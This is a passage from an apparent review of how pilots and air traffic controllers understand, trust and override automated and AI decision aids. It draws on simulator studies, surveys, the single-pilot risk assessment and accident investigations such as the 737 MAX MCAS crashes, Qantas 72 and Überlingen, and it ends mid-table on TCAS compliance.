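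The display also varied in how much it explained. The simplest version showed only the suggested heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added a text explanation that included the intended separation. More explanation did not generally raise acceptance or agreement, and in some cases both were highest with the simplest display.

Controllers' preferred separation may account for this. In the second Italian conflict, the researchers compared two groups of nine controllers. The first group usually left about as much space between aircraft as the optimised advice did, while the second group's habits differed more from the advice. With the fullest display, the typical controller in the first group left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. The second group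 seems to have learned from the text how far the advice was from what they wanted. The groups were small and the researchers made many comparisons, so the pattern needs confirmation, but it supports their view that explanations should help controllers make an informed choice, whether or not they accept the advice.

Many of these overrides were small. Controllers could "nudge" the advice by keeping the same aircraft and direction of turn but changing the heading by a few degrees. A log that records only acceptance or rejection would omit these nudges, from which a developer could learn that the plan was sound but the margin was too wide. Controllers in Italy could not reject the advice outright, so rejection rates can't be compared between the two simulations.

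### Heat maps and storyboards

ARTIMATION, another European project, tested visual explanations of a genetic algorithm, which is an optimiser rather than a learned model. It improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds by combining and altering them. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts (instructors and former controllers) and 10 students near the end of their training.

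The simplest display showed the proposed routes and the instructions for carrying them out. A heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. It also showed how long a controller could wait before turning each aircraft. A storyboard presented the solution as a series of steps, with a less efficient alternative and the last safe moment to act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of these displays for up to a minute, and drew the solution they would use. They then rated statements from 1 to 5.

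| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
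| I would like to use the tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The explanations made the solution harder to understand and did not make the reasons for it any clearer. Participants may have found the plain routes clear enough, since a controller can often see why a turn solves a conflict. If so, the extra colours and panels gave them more to read without adding information they needed.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, apparently from the same 21 people. Workload, which they estimated from electrical activity in the brain, was lower with the heat map than with the plain display. Both experts and students were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map.

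This contradicts the ratings in the table, where the heat map scored a full point lower for future use. Nearly all of those averages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from nine people rather than 21. The larger sample would make the favourable result on willingness more credible, but the contradiction is a reason not to rely heavily on either result. The lower workload could mean either that the heat map made the solution easier to check or that people looked at the green areas and checked less.

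### Explanation at higher levels of automation

The TAPAS project tested learned models at three automation levels from Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management. The human starts every action at the first two levels and monitors the machine's actions at the third. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (2022), Valle, Lema and colleagues report running two three-day exercises with staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service. They relied on observation, questionnaires and discussion, and don't say how many people took part.

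In one exercise, staff planned the next day's traffic. A reinforcement learning system looked for sectors (blocks of airspace) where demand would exceed capacity by more than 10%, then delayed flights on the ground or limited their altitude. A separate decision tree imitated the system's choices to explain them. This raises the validity problem that EASA leaves open in EXP-17.

The planners found the explanations appropriate but too detailed. The explanations showed every step of the calculation, which the planners thought might be useful for training or certification, but they would not consult the steps during their work. They wanted to see how the solution would affect each sector, such as how many flights it would delay. They were willing to let the system act by itself, with little explanation, if it proved reliable. They already trusted a EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays without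 showing its reasoning, because it solves the problem.

Overriding the new system was awkward for planners at the second level. The system solved problems in several sectors together, so a planner who disliked one delay had to accept or reject the whole plan. An explanation of that delay would have been of limited use without a way to change it.

The other exercise involved live conflicts in simulated traffic over Madrid. The system predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and listed each one with a ranking of possible instructions. It showed the time to the conflict and how close the aircraft would come, but it did not explain how the model had reached its ranking. Controllers considered this information sufficient. They often had little time to act, and they thought their own experience told them most of what an explanation would. They preferred to see one solution first and to ask for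 others if necessary.

The controllers tended to accept solutions that worked even when they would have chosen differently. At the third level, they also had to deal with malfunctions, and in every such run the controller noticed the problem and took over the remaining conflicts. They did better than the participants in the student experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, who missed some of the conflicts that their aid had missed. However, the Madrid controllers were well trained and practiced, and the researchers expected them to cope. The controllers feared that years of monitoring would leave them unable to recover in a complex situation. They wanted the system to alert them to its own malfunctions, which would help only with faults it could detect.

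### Showing the limits within which an operator can act

One way to avoid these disagreements is to show controllers which actions are safe and let them choose. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes several displays of this kind. In one, the controller selects an aircraft and sees red zones covering the combinations of heading and speed that would bring it into conflict, and can choose any combination outside them. The Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, put a tool based on this idea into operation in 2024.

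Such a display explains the traffic rather than a machine's reasoning. It suits controllers who solve the same conflict in different ways, but it does not necessarily lead them to the most efficient solution. Zou and colleagues therefore built a planner that uses the same map of safe and unsafe areas to find a route. In a simulated Dutch sector, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds, quick enough for a controller to try out changes and see the results at once. The researchers distinguish between a program that somebody can inspect and one that its users understand. An engineer can trace each step of the planner's search, but they did not test whether controllers understood it better.

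This distinction is especially important for people supervising uncrewed traffic, where software may plan most of the routes. Borst and Zou have proposed combining two kinds of transparency. *Operational* transparency gives supervisors traffic information that helps them stay aware of the situation and step in on time, while *engineering* transparency concerns the algorithm. A supervisor watching several drones approach a closed landing site would first need to see which ones were affected, how long each could wait and where else it could go. The supervisor could usually find out later why the planner had not rerouted them, unless the reason was needed to predict whether the next drone would also approach the closed site.

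Borst and Zou developed their scheme for planners that search through possible routes and can show which options they rejected and why. It may not carry over easily to learned models, because a neural network may have no comparable list of rejected options. A supervisor could then see the danger clearly and still be unable to tell what the system would do about it.

### Hawk, Falcon and the standards of good controlling

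Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built agents that can control simulated traffic by themselves. Keane and colleagues place these agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, because the agents choose and carry out actions with some possibility of human override. Procter and colleagues report preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched two of the agents, Hawk and Falcon, and commented aloud. The researchers don't say how many controllers took part. They wanted to know whether the controllers could make sense of the agents, and did not measure how well the controllers could take over from them.

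Falcon begins with the most efficient route for each arriving aircraft, finds the other aircraft that affect it, then adjusts all of their routes together. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer any longer plan from a list of its past instructions. Both displays highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the agent could do with a selected aircraft. Falcon's display also showed its plans.

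The highlighting helped controllers diagnose some mistakes, such as when Hawk was too cautious about an aircraft that was only slowly catching up with another. But the controllers were baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. A competent controller would have released it, and nothing on the display explained why Hawk had not.

This gap resembles the missing traffic data in the Hanover ranking. A list of relevant aircraft can show that an agent has considered something unimportant, but is much less useful for explaining why the agent has failed to do something. To explain a delay in releasing an aircraft, Hawk might need to show the condition that had to be met first.

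An agent could also be transparent and safe without earning the controllers' trust. They judged it by the standards they applied to colleagues, which include more than keeping aircraft apart. One controller described feeling more negative about an agent each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The agent might still separate them in time, but acting late creates extra work and leaves fewer options if something else goes wrong. Seeing the agent's reasoning made late planning easier to notice.

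Such distrust can be reasonable even if the agent has kept aircraft safely apart in every run, because an experienced controller may know of situations outside those runs where late planning would fail. But some professional standards may exist mainly because people can only attend to a few things at once, and an agent that can recalculate every few seconds may not need to plan as early as a person does. Researchers would have to test late planning under difficult conditions to find out whether the controllers were detecting a danger or a difference in style.

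Carvell and colleagues reported in 2026 on Bluebird's tests of AI agents, which involve human controllers and use a regulated assessment framework. According to Keane and colleagues, the project's framework draws on the basic course that trainee en-route controllers take at NATS. Trainee standards give developers a more specific target than whether observers liked an agent. Passing would not by itself show that an agent is ready for service, because a course designed for people may not test for mistakes that only software makes.

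*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent designed to make both its safety and its reasons easier to check. Mallard is built for airspace with fixed parallel lanes. It chooses from strategies that controllers already use and tests each plan in a simulation before acting. The simulation covers changes in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of communication. Each instruction is linked to the conflict it is meant to solve and the condition that triggers it, so a controller could trace why an aircraft had to change lanes.

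Early walkthroughs with UK controllers suggest that Mallard's behaviour fits expert reasoning. Its design also addresses Kent and colleagues' complaint that optimising programs can produce routes that are mathematically sound but look erratic to controllers. However, this solution depends largely on fixed lanes, which many of today's sectors don't have.

### What experts and trainees need, and when

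Experienced controllers may need less explanation of individual conflicts because they can already see why a solution would work. The Spanish controllers said this about themselves. In the French experiment, Cartocci and colleagues found that students expected the AI to have a greater effect on their work performance than the experts expected. Trainees might therefore learn more from an explanation, but they are less able to tell when it is wrong. Most of the experts were instructors, who may judge a display partly by how well it would teach.

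Experience changes which details are useful, as well as how many. A trainee may need to know that turning one aircraft behind another requires less space than turning it in front. An expert already knows this but may need to know that the agent has assumed a pilot will respond within ten seconds. Shortening the trainee's explanation would not give the expert that information.

Detailed explanations are usually most useful before or after live work. During the TAPAS trials, people studied the explanations while learning the system, then largely stopped consulting them. For live conflicts, the controllers mainly wanted to know which aircraft were involved, how much time was left, how close the aircraft would get, what the best solution was, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They didn't need to see the steps in the calculation outside training or review.

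Cartocci and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that explanations are most valuable when controllers must document a decision or when they disagree with the AI. Documentation can usually wait until traffic is light, but a disagreement may have to be settled within seconds. A controller who wants to turn an aircraft left when the system proposes right needs to know immediately whether the system has detected traffic on the left. The system could mark that traffic on the radar display and explain the rest of its reasoning later.

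Reviewing many such disagreements would also help distinguish controllers' preferences from system errors. If controllers keep rejecting a safe turn because they want a wider margin, the developer could make the margin adjustable. The system has a fault if they keep rejecting turns because the aircraft would then conflict with a third one. Asking for a reason at the time would add work at a busy moment, so an instructor could replay the traffic after the shift and ask then. Controllers might misremember their reasons, as Mosier and colleagues found with pilots, but the recording would at least show whether there was a third aircraft.

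## What pilots, controllers and expert assessments say

Researchers have to ask pilots how often automation surprises them on ordinary flights, and controllers whether they would accept a system that nobody has built, because they can't find out either in a simulator. The answers concern conventional automation or AI systems that respondents had to imagine.

### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

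Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots about three ways of sharing control with cockpit automation: management by consent, in which the automation waits for the pilot's approval; management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot stops it; and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the main reason they gave was control.

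Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. For example, a pilot might let software change a radio frequency without asking, but not turn the aircraft. Management by exception carries a risk when workload is high, because a busy pilot is less likely to notice an unwanted action in time to veto it, but requests for consent also take attention.

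In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. Both can be true in the same cockpit, because a pilot may switch off one function by accident and struggle to disengage another.

Pilots may also consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems: When and why it breaks down*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied how well 30 Boeing 757 pilots could judge the automation's proposed goals and actions in eight descents. They varied the time pressure, the display and the type of conflict.

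*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, describes a dilemma for air traffic controllers who manage by exception. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem, but waiting for that evidence may leave too little time to solve it. Dekker and Woods had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through an imagined future system in which aircraft had more freedom to choose their paths and controllers handled the exceptions.

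### EASA's survey on AI ethics

Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports on a survey of 231 aviation professionals who work with AI or are affected by it. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% for national aviation authorities, and most had more than ten years' experience. Berlenga doesn't say how many were pilots or controllers. The survey closed in January 2024, 20 months before EASA (2025) released the results, so the answers predate much of the recent progress in AI.

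Respondents read eight imagined situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The table covers the five situations most relevant to safety work. It counts ratings of 5 to 7 as acceptance and 1 to 3 as rejection, leaving out people who skipped the question.

| Imagined situation | What respondents had to accept | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system on the ground tracks a lone pilot's heart, brain activity and eye movements | "having an AI system measuring your physiological reaction to workload" | 52% | 35% |
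| An assistant can break off a landing and climb away (a go-around), and the pilot can override it | Letting AI "automatically take over and initiate a go-around manoeuvre" | 50% | 34% |
| AI grades an aircraft's structure green, amber or red, and an engineer signs it off | Relying on the AI assessment in a check they are responsible for | 49% | 35% |
| An AI controller resolves conflicts while a human planner coordinates traffic in and out of the sector | "using an AI-based system teaming with you" | 58% | 20% |
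| A cyberattack disables an AI controller after years of service, and people must take over | "that you are ready to perform without the AI-based system support" | 33% | 49% |

More people accepted the AI controller than the go-around assistant, although the controller has more authority (the assistant would be close to Level 2A). The two questions were worded differently, so this doesn't show that aviation professionals prefer systems with more authority. The go-around question made the AI's takeover explicit and used the phrase "challenging situation" for landing, while the teaming question only mentioned teaming. When asked in milder terms about their comfort with the go-around assistant, 60% of respondents answered positively.

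Berlenga interprets the low ratings in the last row as discomfort with AI replacing controllers. But the questions were about the respondents' own skills, and an engineer who has never controlled traffic would have good reason to give a low rating. Still, the two rows about AI controllers show that most respondents would work with a system that resolves conflicts by itself, but only a third felt ready to take over from one.

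In the cyberattack scenario, controllers trained in a simulator every three months and had to intervene about once a year. Respondents who didn't feel ready most often asked for regular manual practice. Their suggestions ranged from practising at least twice a year to spending half their time on manual control.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one situation, though each had eight chances to do so. Berlenga asked only those who gave a low acceptance rating to explain why, so the comments come from critics. In comments on the go-around assistant, they most often demanded human oversight and next most often raised concerns about accountability. One respondent pointed out that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach with one limit exceeded if there is enough margin to correct it. An automatic system would turn some of those landings into go-arounds.

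Survey respondents also said who should answer for a loss of separation caused by a failure of the AI controller. The most common choice was the air traffic service provider, which 34% held responsible and 39% held accountable. Only 13% held the human planner responsible, and 6% held the planner accountable. But the question stated that the AI had failed. It would have been harder to answer if the planner had seen the bad instruction in time to override it. One critic of the system feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Nearly all respondents (227 of 231) wanted rules on accountability.

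### An assessment of flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft has only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both.

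Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the first arrangement. They listed the situations that two-pilot crews deal with, from radio calls to engine failures, and judged what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two experiments in simulators of the Airbus A320 and A350, which have conventional automation.

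The team concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots at work. This is a weaker conclusion than finding it unsafe. Manufacturers had not given details of some systems they plan to provide for a lone pilot, so the team could not estimate how well those systems would work.

Several of the problems would make override less likely or slower:

- **Fatigue:** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
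- **Incapacitation:** In an older simulation, a second pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The team found no instrument that could match a human colleague. In cruise, even a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time, so a lack of input proves little.
- **Waking up:** A pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so a lone pilot who calls for help may not get much at first.
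- **Cross-checking:** Software could check some predictable tasks, but the team found no replacement for a second pilot's check on every decision.

In the A350 experiment reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews dealt with a passenger's worsening illness on one flight and the loss of two hydraulic systems on another. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until calling the captain back. During the medical emergency, the median rating for mental demand while alone was only 3 out of 10, but one pilot gave 8.5. After the hydraulic failures, three of the nine pilots gave ratings between 8 and 10. Several pilots could therefore be close to their limit even when the average rating is acceptable.

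In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot started a diversion before the captain was back on duty. In four of those cases, the crew later chose a different airport. One pilot had set off for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed because of strong crosswinds. The captains had been waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, so they were not groggy when they returned, as they might have been on a real flight.

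In January 2025, before the final report appeared, EASA announced that it would decide on reduced-crew operations in 2030 rather than 2027, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, EASA said it would concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for ordinary two-pilot flights, such as systems that reduce workload or monitor alertness. It would consider smaller crews only if that experience showed a safety benefit. In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that near-term uses of AI in aviation were likely to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

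### The explanations people ask for

Critics of the go-around assistant wrote little about explanation, which accounted for 21 of the 330 points that Berlenga counted. In ten of those 21, critics wanted deep knowledge of how the AI works, which training could provide. In others, they wanted clear instructions at the right moment, which could come from a short message on the display. Critics of the AI controller also wanted to know how accurate it was and how to deal with its errors. In the simulator studies described earlier, pilots and controllers mostly wanted facts about the situation, and traffic planners would accept little explanation from a system that had proved reliable.

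Some returning A350 captains read the aircraft's system displays for themselves, while others first heard the lone pilot's account of what had happened. Rutten and colleagues thought the spoken account helped the captain learn which facts had mattered to the other pilot, but they also saw a risk that the captain would adopt that pilot's diagnosis. An AI system that explains its own decision creates the same risk, which a captain could reduce by looking at the displays first.

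Several of these pilots wanted software that would recommend an alternate airport as a second opinion for someone flying alone. They suggested that it consider the weather and the aircraft's landing performance, but they didn't mention traffic, which the Hanover ranking also left out. These were comments after a simulator session, not a specification, but a developer who built exactly what the pilots described would repeat the Hanover ranking's mistake.

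### What pilots' associations and manufacturers want

The European Cockpit Association opposes smaller crews and argues that making economic gains or even innovation the primary goal tends to harm flight safety. When the study came out, the pilots' federation IFALPA called it "a clear validation" of safety concerns that were "now supported by science". Aviationline reprinted the statement as *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. IFALPA's claim goes somewhat further than the study, which found that equal safety had not been demonstrated, but IFALPA added that the result was not a final verdict.

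Pilots' associations have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit because their members' jobs depend on it. But those members also know the work best, and the A350 experiment supported their concern about losing the second pilot's check.

Airbus and Dassault have argued for having one pilot at the controls during the cruise only, with higher experience and health standards for pilots who fly alone. The reasons given in AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* are a growing shortage of pilots and better sleep for the second pilot, who could use a proper rest area instead of napping in the cockpit. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights should be easier to sell.

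The size of that benefit is unclear. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of such a change. Yet they also describe the aim as reducing the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which sometimes carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting. The pilots in the A350 experiment worried that, if the limits were relaxed, waking a colleague early could prevent the flight from reaching its destination within the permitted hours. A lone pilot who was unsure whether a problem was serious would then have a strong reason not to ask for help.

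For now, manufacturers have less to gain from pushing for single-pilot operations. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may remain at the research stage for some years.

Controllers had little part in this debate. Their international federation, IFATCA, joined the study's consultation group, but *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists it at only the first of three workshops. The outcome affects controllers directly, because they would have to clear a path for an aircraft if its only waking pilot stopped answering the radio.

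### When to rely on what people say

In the A350 experiment, the researchers told the captains not to act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return, to allow for the effects of sleep. Five of the nine captains broke this rule during the medical emergency, and six broke it after the hydraulic failures. The captains were wide awake and responsible for the flight. Several pilots said afterwards that a fixed waiting period felt artificial. A survey asking whether captains should wait until they are fully alert would probably have found broad agreement, because respondents would not have been dealing with a failing aircraft.

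The simulator can mislead in the other direction. Some pilots said that on a real flight they would have waited longer before waking the captain. In the simulator, waking the captain would not annoy anyone who lost sleep or make an airline reschedule anything. The pilots' account may therefore be a better guide to real flights than what they did in the simulator.

Self-ratings need particular caution. The returning captains rated their situation awareness at about 50 out of 70, while the pilots who had been flying alone rated theirs at 39. Leaving the cockpit is unlikely to have improved the captains' awareness, so the lone pilots may have been more conscious of what they didn't know.

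Surveys are still the best source for events that leave no record. A pilot who nods off for a minute may never report it. In the survey of European pilots for the reduced-crew study, respondents mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of impairment, and many wrote that they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. The survey can't give a reliable rate, because pilots with such experiences may have been more likely to answer, but it shows that the problem exists on today's two-pilot flights.

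Asking people is also the most direct way to learn what they would refuse to work with. Engineers can measure how accurately a sensor detects drowsiness, but they also need to know whether pilots would agree to wear it. On average, respondents to EASA's survey leaned slightly toward distrust when asked whether data on a pilot's body would stay private. One respondent, asked what would make such monitoring acceptable, answered, "Nothing. Would quit job." ECA and IFALPA's joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, has a separate heading for the rights of aviation professionals over data.

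## Accidents and service experience with systems that act on their own

Unlike surveys and simulators, flight recorders and radar tracks show what crews did when lives were at stake and they had to overrule a machine, or give way to one, within seconds or minutes. All the systems in this section are conventional automation, so we can learn little from them about how operators would cope with the stranger mistakes a learned model might make.

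### An automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it.

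False readings activated MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, on two flights that crashed soon after take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs both flights from the preliminary accident reports.

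Pilots could counter MCAS in two ways. Switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed the stabiliser, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. Two cutout switches stopped MCAS for good but also cut off the pilots' electric trim, so the crew then had to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

The Lion Air crew didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. They reversed its first movements and then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

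A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That captain turned the cutout switches off, turned them back on, saw the problem return, and turned them off again. The crew trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight. The captain then told an engineer about airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, none of which would have led the next crew to the cutout switches.

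The Ethiopian crew had more guidance because, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued a directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled electric trim, the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to trim it by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that they had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

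### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it immediately, and treat continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure.

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

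On the Ethiopian flight, the captain made his first correction about 12 seconds after MCAS began a nine-second movement of the stabiliser. The Lion Air crew also made their first correction only after a ten-second movement had ended. Diagnosing the problem took much longer. MCAS paused whenever a pilot trimmed against it, so it didn't look like the continuous runaway that the procedure described. The bad sensor that had triggered MCAS was also making the captain's control column vibrate to warn of a stall and setting off airspeed and altitude alerts.

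Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but none of these other alerts, because the company was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The participants were also unusually well prepared. Boeing test pilots practised overriding MCAS in simulator tests in 2016, according to Aerospace America.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots' responses. It also called for displays that direct crews to the most urgent action. It compared the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that the airspeed probes were blocked.

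Boeing's redesign of MCAS relies less on the pilot. Shepardson (2019) reports that the new version can't operate if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can act only once unless the problem has completely cleared. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the new version would not have operated on either flight.

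### Protection against a stall that wasn't happening

Checking more sensors doesn't remove the danger entirely. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with three independent sources of angle-of-attack data, twice pitched down without a command from its crew. In normal operation, the A330's flight control computers lower the nose if they detect that the aircraft is close to a stall.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, Western Australia, 7 October 2008* (2011) traced the aircraft's dives to a data unit that sent brief false values. The aircraft's computers compared values from three such units. If one of the two units they mainly used disagreed with the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This normally worked, but it could fail if two false values arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

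In the two minutes before the first dive, the autopilot disconnected, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated, and the crew heard false warnings that the aircraft was both stalling and flying too fast. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls. Then the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

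The aircraft descended 690 feet before it returned to its assigned altitude. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and the sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

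More powerful controls might have shortened the first dive, but no pilot could have reacted quickly enough to prevent most of the injuries. The crew had a better opportunity in the two minutes before the dive, when they could have switched off the faulty unit's air data with an overhead button. They had no reason to, because the fault message concerned a different part of the unit, which measured the aircraft's motion.

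Airbus later gave crews a procedure for this failure and redesigned the software. The investigators found no other dive caused by the design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours.

### Whether a pilot can exceed the limits

Like Airbus's other fly-by-wire airliners, the A330 uses computers to pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits on pitch, bank, speed and structural load. If enough systems fail, they switch to simpler modes with fewer protections. The computers on the Qantas flight did this just after the second dive, which turned off the stall protection that had caused both dives.

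Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787 use soft limits. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it. The 737 MAX has conventional controls. Its MCAS software followed the same policy of letting pilots override it, but only nominally, because it kept repeating each movement they overruled.

Supporters of soft limits argue that a pilot may need to overstress an aircraft to avoid hitting something. They often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about twice the load the aircraft was designed for, and landed it damaged. Supporters of hard limits reply that an aircraft with Airbus-style protections would probably not have entered the dive. Hard limits also help a startled pilot close to the ground, who can pull the stick all the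 way back and get nearly all the wing's available lift without judging where it will stall.

Accident totals can't show whether hard or soft limits are safer, because the two manufacturers' fleets differ in age, routes and many other ways. Hard limits protect better against bad handling, while soft limits protect better against bad data if the pilot has time to override them. The pilot had almost no time in the Qantas dives, so they seem to be weaker evidence for soft limits than they first appear.

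### Why pilots follow TCAS over a controller

Pilots are most explicitly expected to defer to a machine when the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects another aircraft dangerously close. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", which the crew normally flies by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If one crew follows a controller's contrary instruction instead, it can put the two aircraft on a collision course even though the other crew responded correctly.

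This is what happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were crossing at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had shut down the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict couldn't get through. The German investigators set out the sequence in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

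| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757 crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
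| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the advisory to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Both aircraft kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The Tupolev crew had some reason to trust the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft 17 months earlier in which a controller had also contradicted TCAS.

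The BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if the controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous, and that they never manoeuvre against it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises crews to notify the controller immediately if an advisory makes them depart from an instruction, and to return to their assigned level once the conflict is over. The controller usually gives up authority over the aircraft's height for less than a minute, but the pilot can still physically refuse to follow the advisory.

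### How often crews comply

Pilots often respond to these advisories too weakly or too late. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and the share that pilots followed correctly depended on the method:

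| Standard for a correct response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has reached the required vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
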